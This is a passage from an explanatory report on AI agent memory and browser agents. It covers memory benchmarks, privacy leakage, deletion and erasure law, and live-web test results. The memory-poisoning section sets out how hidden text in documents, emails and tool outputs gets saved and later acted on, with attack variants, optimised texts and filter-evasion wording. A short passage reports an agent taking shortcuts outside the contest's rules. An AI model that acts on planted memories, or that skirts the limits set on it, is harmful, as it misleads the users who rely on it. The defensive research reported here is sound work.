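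Mistakes can also enter the memory. In the Tampere study, the harness saved each answer without recording whether it was correct, so an agent that chose the wrong television in the first session could base its choice of stand on that television in the next.

Newer models do better on linked work but still often fail to finish it. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and lets them keep memories and learned skills throughout. Given one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 percent of tasks. These scores measure the whole agent, so they do not isolate how much memory contributed.

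### The gains customers report

Companies that sell or use memory products describe much larger benefits. In its announcement of memory for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic reports that the Japanese internet company Rakuten cut "first-pass errors" by 97 percent, cost by 27 percent and latency by 34 percent. Wisedocs reports that memory made its document verification 30 percent faster.

The announcement does not define a first-pass error or give the number of tasks, the error rate before the change, or the system Rakuten used for comparison. A fall of 97 percent could mean errors dropped from 30 percent of tasks to about 1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. If Rakuten changed its prompts or its model at the same time, some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Vendors also choose which customers to feature.

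Even so, Rakuten's figure and the Tampere results could both be accurate. A company's agents may do similar jobs day after day, so one saved correction can prevent the same error hundreds of times. In the Tampere study, every task began with an empty memory, and the agent had only six steps to benefit from what it saved. Mem0 reduced the share of failed steps there from 76 to 68 percent, which in Rakuten's terms is about 10 percent fewer errors.

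Buying ink every month is more like Rakuten's repeated work than a chain of six new purchases. One saved correction about the cartridge size could keep the agent from repeating the same wrong order. An office could measure the benefit by running the agent with and without memory on the same past requests and counting the wrong orders.

### What memory discloses

A more complete memory gives an agent more to reveal. The ink agent might know the office's delivery address and that the manager is on medical leave. A message to the shop about a late parcel should include the address but not mention the leave. This example illustrates contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

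HEAMS applies the theory to 729 tasks in which an agent drafts an email or chat message. The memory holds some facts that are suitable to share with the recipient and others that aren't. The five systems with memory each disclosed at least one unsuitable fact in 58 to 72 percent of their drafts. HippoRAG 2, which had the best score on BEAM, wrote helpful messages in 95 percent of tasks but leaked unsuitable facts in 72 percent. The agent with no memory wrote a helpful message only a third of the time, but it hardly ever leaked, so it produced more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than any of the five.

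Goel and colleagues then added a recall policy to MilaMem, in which a second model checked each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive facts unless the task clearly needed them. The share of drafts with a leak fell from 58 to 32 percent, while the share of helpful drafts fell from 75 to 70 percent. Drafts that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31 to 46 percent. The team tried the policy only with MilaMem, but it runs outside the memory system, so developers could add it to others. The facts and the labels for what each recipient should see came from a synthetic dataset, and the team did not check the labels independently.

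### Inspecting, deleting and correcting memories

Users need to know what an agent has stored before they can manage it. In another HEAMS test, a user asks the agent what it has stored on a subject. Scores, which give partial credit, ranged from 66 percent for Letta to 84 percent for keeping the history in context. Even that method met every requirement in only 58 percent of cases. Some answers left out stored facts or their sources, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a page that lists its memories.

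The systems did worse when asked to forget. HEAMS counts a deletion as successful only if the agent could recall the fact before the request and no longer reveals it afterward. MilaMem carried out 47 of 100 requests, Letta 19, and the other three systems none.

Those zeros reflect the test software as well as the products. To compare the systems, the team connected each one through an adapter, code that translates a common set of commands. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the adapter did not expose that function. HippoRAG 2 could delete a passage only if it received the exact text, which an ordinary request to forget doesn't supply. Letta's agent could edit its core memory but could not remove items from its archive or past conversations. A company that used these products directly might get better results, particularly with Mem0.

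Even with a working delete function, a request in ordinary language to forget something is hard to carry out, because one fact can appear in many places. The harness in this test saved each exchange, so asking about a fact could create another copy of it. MilaMem searched for ten likely records and could delete at most five per request. Goel and colleagues also cite another benchmark, Bemula, in which no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5 percent of requests to forget. The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked them to.

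No system scored above 3.7 percent on corrections, but this test was harder than changing a single entry because each question concerned a fact that depended on the corrected one. This is like the manager telling the agent about the new printer and then asking which cartridge to buy. An answer that mentioned both the old and the new cartridge would fail.

Users could instead tell the system in advance what not to store. With a retention policy such as "Do not retain the user's health information", MilaMem later recalled at most 16 percent of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 16 percent of the facts it was allowed to keep. About two-thirds of the facts blocked under the policy were ones MilaMem was allowed to keep, including most of the permitted facts about government identity documents.

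### The law on erasure and the controls in products

A failed deletion can also be a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. It must also tell anyone it has passed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. People have a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected.

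The right to erasure has exceptions, such as records an organisation must keep by law. California has a similar right to deletion. It applies mainly to larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to respond.

The GDPR has no special rule for agents, so it applies to their memories as it does to any other record. Suppose the ink agent has noted that a former receptionist signed for deliveries on Tuesdays, and the receptionist asks for the note to be deleted. The office would normally be responsible for answering the request because it decides what the agent is for, and the company that stores the memory would act on the office's instructions. The office might have to keep an invoice with the receptionist's name on it for tax purposes, but it would have little reason to keep a note of the days that person worked.

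An agent that says it has forgotten something may still have it stored. HEAMS measures whether the agent still reveals a fact, but does not inspect its storage. MilaMem's delete function hides a record from searches but leaves it in a raw log, which probably does not count as erasure. Britain's data-protection regulator accepts that deleted data may remain in backups for a while if the organisation does not use it and eventually overwrites it.

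A developer who uses Claude Managed Agents can remove information about the receptionist from a memory file and its past versions. To remove it completely, the developer would also have to clear it from the session transcripts and, after a dream, from the original memory store.

Consumer products can also hold the same fact in more than one place. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it warned that deleting a chat did not erase the memories made from it. ChatGPT now also draws on past chats, so a user may have to delete both the memory and the conversation to remove a fact. The memory summary is incomplete, so a fact missing from it may still be stored. Gemini users have to check both their saved instructions and their past chats.

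## Memory poisoning and its defences

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content saved in an agent's persistent memory. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window, but saved content can affect later sessions, so the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose the ink agent reads an email in March that falsely claims the office has changed suppliers, and saves the claim as a fact. The manager deletes the email, but in April the agent retrieves the saved claim with its other notes about ink and orders from the attacker's shop.

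For memory poisoning to work, the write function U has to carry the attacker's text from the session's record into the memory store, the text has to survive later updates, the read function R has to select it for a later request, and the model has to act on it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three of these steps: insertion, retrieval and action. They tested six models by hiding text in ordinary documents to try to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. In one version, a separate program managed the memory, and the false memories were meant to change what an agent did later. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false memories reached the store in 5.5 percent of attempts. For later tasks on a related subject, the program retrieved 94 percent of the stored false memories, and the agent acted on 60 percent of those it received. Multiplying the three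 rates gives an overall success rate of about 3 percent. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 (46.5, 96 and 79 percent) gives about 35 percent.

Most of the difference between the two models comes from insertion. Once a false memory was in the context window, Claude also acted on it more often than not. When the later task had nothing to do with the false memory, the retrieval rate fell to between 13 and 18 percent across the six models, so a false note about ink suppliers would usually go unused until someone ordered ink.

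### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four write channels, or routes by which text an agent reads can become a memory.

In the simplest form of memory poisoning, a web page or document explicitly tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as if the user had asked. In a variant, the instruction takes effect only when the user gives a reply they are likely to give anyway, such as "yes".

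Many agents have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant or important, so an attacker can get a false statement saved without commanding the agent to save it. A document might misstate where staff should enter their passwords, which the agent would save as a fact, or contain an invented record of a successful past task, which it would save as an experience worth repeating.

Attackers can also poison memory through summarisation. Some agents save a summary of what happened when the context window fills up or a session ends. The prompts for this usually don't include an instruction to separate the manager's words from a stranger's. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places so that it seems important, or make a document long enough to trigger the summary while the hostile text is still in the window.

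After finishing a task, some agents save the steps as a skill to use next time. If a hostile page has added a step, the skill will include it. Some agents also revise their skills after each use. Dash and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse, because the agent assumes that a step works if it causes no error.

The team built a test called MPBench around these channels, with 3,240 cases in seven areas, including email, web browsing and files. In each case, an agent does a task that exposes it to one planted text, and a language model checks whether the agent's memory then contains the attacker's message. In a new session, the user asks about a related subject, and the same language model checks whether the agent follows the planted memory. The team ran the test on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "followed" is the percentage of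 saved texts that influenced the later session.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: saved (%) | OpenClaw: followed (%) | Hermes: saved (%) | Hermes: followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save | Explicit instruction | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeated claim | Summarisation | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
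| False fact | Standing policy | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False record of success | Standing policy | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Extra step in a task | Experience into procedure | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

OpenClaw has no figures in the last row because it does not turn experience into procedures. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their harnesses. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

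Another model might give different figures. Also, in the email, Slack and web cases, the test placed the hostile text beside the user's request and labelled it untrusted, rather than having the agent fetch it.

### Why some memory designs are easier to poison

MPBench checks one later session, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single planted text through up to 60 sessions and compares five memory systems. Its 155 runs consist of ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, normally in the first session. Every later session starts with a fresh context window, so the text can return only through memory. A run counts as affected if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.

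The team also optimised the texts by having a second model rewrite each one over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. The table covers the 93 runs that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The first three columns of figures are for the text before optimisation.

| Memory system | Stored (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted on when retrieved (%) | Runs affected, original text (%) | Runs affected, optimised text (%) |
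|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 38.7 | 66.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

Four of the five systems stored nearly every planted text and differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow links from a short fact back to the original episode, so both tend to return the attacker's words. Graphiti also keeps the episode, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted. In one banking run, it stored the planted text exactly but returned facts that omitted it. Mem0 failed to store about 40 percent of the texts, probably because it reduces each session to a few short facts.

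This protection is partly accidental. Graphiti and Mem0 drop hostile text because they drop detail in general, and an attacker can adapt to that. Optimising the hostile text raised the rate at which Mem0 stored it from 61 to 77 percent. With Letta, the larger change was in how often the agent obeyed the text after retrieving it, which rose from 24 to 64 percent.

A test of ordinary prompt injection can miss this attack because the agent may not act on the injected text until a later session. With the optimised texts and Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in the first session in only 4 percent of runs, and in a later session in 30 percent.

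A long history of harmless memories weakened the attack. For 31 runs that mixed all four kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first loaded each memory with an average of 48 past conversations, or about 500 messages. The systems stored the planted text about as often as without this history, but they now had many more memories to choose from when retrieving. Letta changed most. Without the history, it retrieved the text in 56 percent of later tasks, and the attack still worked more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta's core memory is always in the context window. With the history, retrieval fell to 8 percent and the attack never worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. The attack still affected the other four systems in 13 to 45 percent of runs, though in no more than about 5 percent of individual tasks.

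*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a very small test on a medical-records agent. The attacker, another user of the same shared memory, tried to make the agent confuse two patients. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time when the memory was empty and 7 percent when it already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question.

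This would protect the ink agent less than it would a busy assistant. The agent adds about a dozen orders a year to its memory, so there would be few true notes about suppliers to offset a false one.

### Cases in real products

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team described companies planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories for profit, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A planted preference is hard for a user to notice. If an assistant has stored that its user trusts a certain ink shop, its advice to buy there looks like any other personal recommendation.

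Dash and colleagues also list two cases from 2025. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one in Google's Gemini, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the other in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The attacks saved a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. They had picked attacks that already worked in their automated tests, so a typical attack would succeed less often, especially on Claude. Still, the results show that the assistants' live versions had no additional safeguard that reliably stopped false memories from being saved.

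### Checking what the agent saves

Filters designed for prompt injection do not reliably stop memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on their own memory poisoning attacks. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to inspect incoming text, caught 68 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. It caught 84 percent of attacks with a visible command or pattern, but only 42.5 percent of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting three of the filters to memory poisoning improved two of them by about nine percentage points and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

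An attack's wording can determine whether a filter detects it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote each attack both as an order and as a false statement of fact or polite request. The filter PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85 percent of the orders and 6 percent of the other versions.

Another easy defence is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, not to save memories just because a document contains instructions to do so. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to refine such a warning. With it, Kimi K2.6 saved 6 percent of false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, down from 95 percent, and the models still saved what users directly asked them to. But when the attacker could adapt to the warning, Kimi's figure rose to 65 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero, so the warning's value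 depends heavily on the model.

These defences judge a text mostly by what it says. Recording where each memory came from gives the system something else to go on, since a change of supplier is more believable from the manager than from an unknown sender. Torres and colleagues built this into a check that runs before an agent saves anything:

1. A language model scores the proposed memory on seven points, including who sent it, whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and whether it contradicts other memories.
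2. Ordinary code combines the scores. It rejects the memory if the total is too low, or at once if the memory looks likely to redirect the agent.
3. A second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first.

Without the check, five agents stored about 98 percent of the hostile emails and calendar invitations and acted on about 60 percent. With it, they stored an average of 15 percent when they used GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that could not apply the check properly, they stored 77 percent. A second check, which examines memories when the agent retrieves them, brought the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish below 12 percent for the first three models and to 20 percent for Llama.

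The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. In a simulated working week, their scores for matching the reference answers typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the one memory system reported in detail. But the attackers in this test did not know about the defence, and Kimi's results suggest that this can matter a lot. The check also gives a colleague's message a trust score of 0.8 out of 1, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's email account starts with a large advantage. Because the check scores many things at once, the test does not show how much the record of a memory's source contributes by itself.

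### Limiting what the agent keeps and recalls

Goel and colleagues used 360 of the MPBench attacks to test policies on what MilaMem may keep and recall. They fed the hostile memories directly to MilaMem instead of having an agent pick them up during a task. The retention policy has a model block suspicious memories before they are stored, while the recall policy has it withhold them after they are retrieved.

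| Policy | Attacks resisted (%) | Lowest rate for any type of attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Retention | 85.0 | 68.3 |
| Recall | 82.2 | 65.0 |
| Both | 88.6 | 68.3 |

Either policy alone removed most of the danger, and using both brought only a few more points. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the team wrote the policies after seeing examples from the benchmark. With any policy in place, results were weakest for planted procedures. But the questions in those cases repeated the attacker's instruction, so memory may not have caused all the failures.

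The test included no harmless memories, so it can't show how many useful ones these policies would block. The same team's privacy policies, described earlier, lost some permitted facts and made drafts slightly less helpful, but the losses from a policy against poisoning could be larger or smaller.

A developer can also have the agent save less. OpenClaw, which is stricter about what it saves, kept out 92 percent of the false facts in MPBench, compared with 35.5 percent for Hermes. A stricter agent also remembers less of what its user tells it, but that might be acceptable for the ink agent. It needs a printer model, a few past orders and a trusted shop, and the office could keep the shop's name in a record that the agent can't change.

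### Asking the user and undoing the damage

An agent could ask for approval before it saves anything. None of these studies measured how well that works, and HEAMS lists it as outside the scope of its tests. The attack that waits for a "yes" gives reason for caution, because it got its message saved in 68 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 76 percent on Hermes by attaching a hidden write to a reply that the user would give anyway. Approval protects better if ordinary software, outside the model's control, shows the manager the exact sentence to be saved and where it came from. A manager asked about every note would soon click without reading. Asking only about a new shop, delivery address or bank account would interrupt an office a few times a year.

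If a false memory gets past the defences, someone has to remove it and any copies the agent has made. In MemoryDojo's runs with optimised text, 37 to 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved hostile content got at least some of it from entries written or altered after the original attack. Deleting the first entry would have left these later entries in place. Asking the agent to forget is also unreliable, since most such requests failed in HEAMS.

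Restoring the whole store to its state before the attack removes the copies too, but it also discards every useful memory saved since then. The developer also has to know when the attack happened, and a planted memory may show no effect for weeks. If the false supplier note arrives the day after an ink order, the agent won't use it until the next order a month later. Anthropic's service keeps most old versions of a memory for about that long.

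## How an agent operates a web browser, and how often it succeeds

The ink agent still has to use the shop's website, even if it remembers the printer and the shop accurately. A browser agent runs the same loop as any other agent, except that each prompt contains the current page and each tool request is an action on that page, such as a click.

### What the model receives and what it can do

The model can receive a page as a screenshot, as code or as an accessibility tree. The code is HTML, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the DOM. The accessibility tree is a simpler version of the DOM that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists buttons, links and fields by name, so the ink shop's tree might contain a button called "Add to basket".

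An agent that works from text picks an element from the tree, while one that works from screenshots gives the coordinates of a point. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prefer screenshots in *BrowserForge* because text representations differ from site to site and change whenever a designer restyles a page. Text can also be long. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) puts a typical accessibility tree at 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, which the agent usually processes again at every step, even when it only has to fill in an email address.

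Screenshots omit anything below the visible part of the page, prices that appear only when the pointer rests on a product, and the options in some dropdown lists, which the browser draws outside the page. The text forms omit what a site draws as a picture, such as the lines in a chart. Some harnesses combine the two by printing labels over the buttons in the screenshot. The best choice may depend on the model. Gaur and Lane cite research in which weaker models did better with compact accessibility trees and stronger ones did better with full HTML.

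Browser agents choose from a small set of actions. The agent that Tang and colleagues used to collect training data has nine: click, type, choose from a list, scroll, press a key, wait, go back, open an address, and finish. It gives screen positions as horizontal and vertical coordinates from 0 to 1,000, so (500, 500) is the middle of a screen of any size.

### A correct decision and a wrong click

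*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites. The paper divides each of the agent's steps into four stages. The model first receives what it needs to know about the page (observation). The harness then extracts an action from the model's text (parsing), the action takes effect on the page (execution), and the harness reports what happened (feedback). A failure at any stage can look like bad reasoning by the model.

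Suppose the ink agent has searched the shop for Model 300 cartridges and needs the large size. The browser window is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and the "Add to basket" button for the large cartridge is 1,200 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top.

1. The harness takes a screenshot, and the company that hosts the model shrinks it to 1,440 by 810 pixels before the model processes it. In the smaller picture, the button is at (900, 450).
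2. The model correctly chooses the large cartridge and writes an instruction to click at (900, 450).
3. The harness extracts the instruction and its two numbers without error.
4. The harness should multiply both numbers by 4/3 to get back to (1,200, 600). Instead it clicks at (900, 450) on the full-size page, where the shop has put the button for the standard cartridge.
5. The basket now holds one item. If the harness reports only that the page changed, the model has reason to treat the click as a success.

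The standard cartridge probably costs less than the large one, so the $60 limit doesn't stop the order.

Han found the same mismatch in the starter code that the contest organisers gave every team. None of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run landed to the right of pixel 1,440 or below pixel 810. After Han corrected the conversion, clicks that had missed three test targets by 122 to 189 pixels landed within 5 pixels of them. The version with this fix solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8, but it also included other changes.

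Parsing sometimes failed because the model added the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, and the harness typed them into search boxes along with the search terms. Shops would then return no results. Because the faulty reply became part of the prompt, the model tended to repeat it. This affected 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of those, and 12 failed.

In one execution problem, the model clicked a dropdown list nine times before giving up, because the open list never appeared in a screenshot. In another, the model could submit a search by ending the text with a line break, according to its instructions, but the harness never pressed Enter. At the feedback stage, the harness wrongly reported that a click inside an embedded frame had changed nothing, so the model abandoned an action that had worked.

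Han used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in all four contest entries, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Apart from chance variation on live sites, the improvement came from the harness. Part of the improvement was due to speed, because the first entry ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks. Han estimates that finishing more tasks accounted for about 7 of the 10 points gained in the second entry.

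Pages also change while an agent is working. Gaur and Lane describe an imagined purchase in which a cookie notice covers the "Add to Cart" button. The agent dismisses the notice, assumes this added the headphones to the cart, then finds the cart empty and starts looking for another product. It reaches the checkout with a $350 pair, although the limit was $200. Gaur and Lane propose a separate model call to read the full page and pass on only the relevant parts. This call would run again only when the address changes, a new control appears, an action fails, or the page changes by itself. They present this as a sketch and have not tested it.

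### Where the browser runs, and who logs in

The shop may require a login at checkout. After the login, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each later request. Anyone who has that cookie can usually act as the logged-in customer without the password, so where the browser stores cookies matters as much as where it stores passwords.

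The agent can work through an extension, a small program added to the browser the office manager already uses. Cookies and saved passwords stay on the manager's computer, and the agent can use any site where the manager is logged in. This is convenient for buying ink, but the manager may also be logged in to the office's bank and email. The contents of the pages the agent visits still go to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the office's own machine.

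A dedicated AI browser, such as ChatGPT Atlas, has the agent built in. It also runs on the user's computer, but it stores its own cookies and passwords and has the old browser's only if the user imports them. An office could log this browser in only to the ink shop.

A remote browser, such as those AWS and Cloudflare offer to developers, runs in a data centre. The provider keeps the browser's cookies on its servers and can discard them when the session ends, or save them in a profile so that the agent is still logged in next month. A remote browser keeps working when the manager closes the laptop, and a developer can run many at once. Tang and colleagues ran up to 300 isolated browsers in parallel to collect their training data.

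The manager can take over a local browser by typing the password into the same window. If the browser is remote, the service shows the manager a live view of the page and sends the keystrokes back to it. OpenAI's Operator, a remote browser agent released in January 2025, handed logins and payments to its user this way and took no screenshots while the user typed. A separate program can instead fill in the password from a vault.

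The agent also has to decide when to pause before an irreversible step, such as a payment. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes small browser models from Microsoft that were trained to do this. The agent should take the step only if the user has authorised it, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If the manager writes "Order two large Model 300 cartridges and submit the purchase", and the agent has the delivery details, it should complete the order. Without permission to submit, it should fill in every page and then ask. An earlier model, Fara-7B, was trained always to stop before such a step, so its users had to finish every purchase themselves.

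Training makes a pause likely but does not guarantee it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4 percent, compared with 22 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic review of the models' actions reduced these rates to 1.8 and 4.3 percent. Ordinary tasks should cause fewer failures than these did.

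Enforcing the pause in the harness is harder when the agent works from screenshots, because software has to check which button is under a click to distinguish a payment from any other click.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an order takes 30 steps, each succeeds with the same probability *p* regardless of the others, and one error ruins the order. The chance of completing the order is then *p*³⁰, which is about 55 percent when each step is 98 percent reliable and about 86 percent when each is 99.5 percent reliable. That 1.5-point improvement would be hard to notice in any single step, but it reduces failed orders from about 45 in 100 to 14.

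But agents can often recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective reliability per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. The table starts from a *p* of 98 percent.

| Errors repaired (%) | Effective reliability per step (%) | Chance of completing 30 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 55 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 74 |
| 75 | 99.5 | 86 |
| 90 | 99.8 | 94 |

An agent that repairs three out of four errors therefore does as well as one that makes only a quarter as many. But to repair an error, the agent has to notice it, try something different and still be able to undo the damage. In Han's tests, when the harness told the model that an action had changed nothing, the model acknowledged this in its written reasoning and then repeated the action. All ten tasks that had been stuck this way stayed stuck. Han therefore had the harness limit how often the agent could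 use certain actions.

Repairs also take time. When Han raised the limit from 40 steps to 80, the agent solved four of eight difficult tasks, up from at most one. Two of the four needed more than 40 steps. A rule meant to stop agents that seemed stuck, by ending a task after six steps without a change, rescued no tasks and cut off one that would have succeeded.

An agent can fix fewer of its mistakes after it has paid. The ink agent can remove the wrong cartridge from the basket before paying, but afterward the office has to send it back. It is therefore worth having the agent or the harness compare the basket with the request just before payment.

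In practice, errors are also not independent. The wrong coordinate conversion affected every click, and a site with an awkward menu will cause trouble on each visit. If agents got every step right at half of all shops and 96 percent of steps right at the other half, the average would still be 98 percent per step, but they would complete about 65 percent of 30-step orders instead of 55 percent. An office that always uses the same shop would do much better or much worse than that average, so a few trial orders there would be more informative than a general score.

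### Browsing compared with structured interfaces

Reducing the number of steps also reduces errors. If the shop offers a structured interface, the agent can send the product number and quantity in one request and get back the contents of the basket as text. The agent doesn't have to convert coordinates, and it gets an error message if the request is missing a field.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for offering such tools to models. An MCP tool usually runs on a server, separately from the shop's web pages. WebMCP, a proposed web standard from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts the tools in the page itself. When the agent opens the shop's page in a browser, the page registers functions such as "search products" and "add to basket". The agent calls these functions instead of looking for buttons. The functions can use the login already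 in that browser, and the user can watch the page change.

If five such calls replaced the 30 steps, an agent that gets each call right 98 percent of the time would complete about 90 percent of orders. A harness can also block a tool called "pay" more easily than an unlabelled click.

The drawback is that someone has to build the tools, and the agent can do only what those tools allow. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that operating the screen is appealing because developers don't need to build a separate connection for every application. An agent with a browser can try any shop that has a website, even one that doesn't support MCP.

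Agents tend to take shortcuts when they can. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and it used this to query sites' data services directly or to visit search engines. These shortcuts produced 58 percent of its correct answers, but Han removed the ability because the contest required agents to use the sites' own controls. A shopping agent has no such rule, so it could use a tool where the shop provides one and the screen everywhere else, though the model could still choose the wrong cartridge with either method.

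### Tests on live websites

Early tests of browser agents mostly used copies of websites. WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on sites that researchers run themselves. Gaur and Lane put the success rate of leading agents on WebArena at roughly 50 percent, and the website Aigazine reports 67.3 percent for GPT-5.4 on a revised version, WebArena-Verified. A copied site never blocks an agent or changes its prices, so these results are easier to reproduce, but they are less informative about real shops.

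Online-Mind2Web has 300 fairly short tasks on 136 popular live websites. Awadallah and colleagues report scores of 72.3 percent for the largest Fara-1.5 model and 83 percent for an agent built on GPT-5.4 that they used to produce training data. Aigazine reports 92.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 70.9 percent for ChatGPT Atlas on the same test. The two GPT-5.4 results may differ by almost ten points partly because the Fara-1.5 team barred its agent from using complex web addresses to skip parts of a site and from taking irreversible actions.

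*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of the web, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites, including specialised business and research sites. The test has three parts, none of which allows the agent to use a search engine. In the first, the agent has to reach the right page. In the second, it also receives a manual for the site. In the third, which has 100 tasks, it has to reach the page and return the correct answer.

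Success rates in the first results, for models from 2025, were low. The best of six agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 37 percent of tasks in the first part, 45 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third, as judged by humans. In the third part it reached the right page in 43 percent of tasks but failed to extract the answer in about half of those. The ink agent could fail in the same way if it found the right product page but mistook the price of one cartridge for the price of a pack of two.

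Newer models have done better on the third part. Han cites a WebRetriever leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent. Han's agent, WebFovea, scored 57 percent on a different, hidden set of 100 tasks, so its higher score does not show that it was better than Opus 4.8.

The tasks in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) are much longer. Many of the 200 are based on the browsing histories of volunteers in the United States and Britain. Each requires work on several sites, such as comparing products between shops or planning a trip. The researchers divided the tasks into an average of six requirements each and allowed the agent 100 steps per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent met every requirement.

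| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46 tasks) | Hard (109 tasks) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.6 took an average of 81 steps per task. An agent with 99 percent effective reliability per step would complete 81 independent steps about 44 percent of the time, which is very close to Opus 4.6's actual score. But Opus 4.6 often failed by gathering information until it ran out of steps, without writing the document the user wanted, rather than by making a single mistake. It reached the 100-step limit in 39 percent of tasks, and it completed many more tasks when allowed 200 steps. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a sound plan and then stopped after a few steps. A full 100-step run with Opus 4.6 took about half an hour and cost about $2.50, which is a lot for an order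 with a $60 limit.

A monthly ink order from a familiar shop is closer to the easy tasks, where Opus 4.6 almost always succeeded. But Jang and colleagues designed the tasks to avoid completing purchases or submitting forms, so their results don't cover the last steps of an order.

Agents still struggle with websites that have difficult controls. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 420 tasks that involve operations such as dragging a map or setting a slider, and visual problems such as reading a chart. The best of eight systems completed 8 percent of the tasks. The average task contains seven such operations and four visual problems, so an agent that got each of the eleven right 80 percent of the time would complete only about 9 percent of tasks.

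### The newest models

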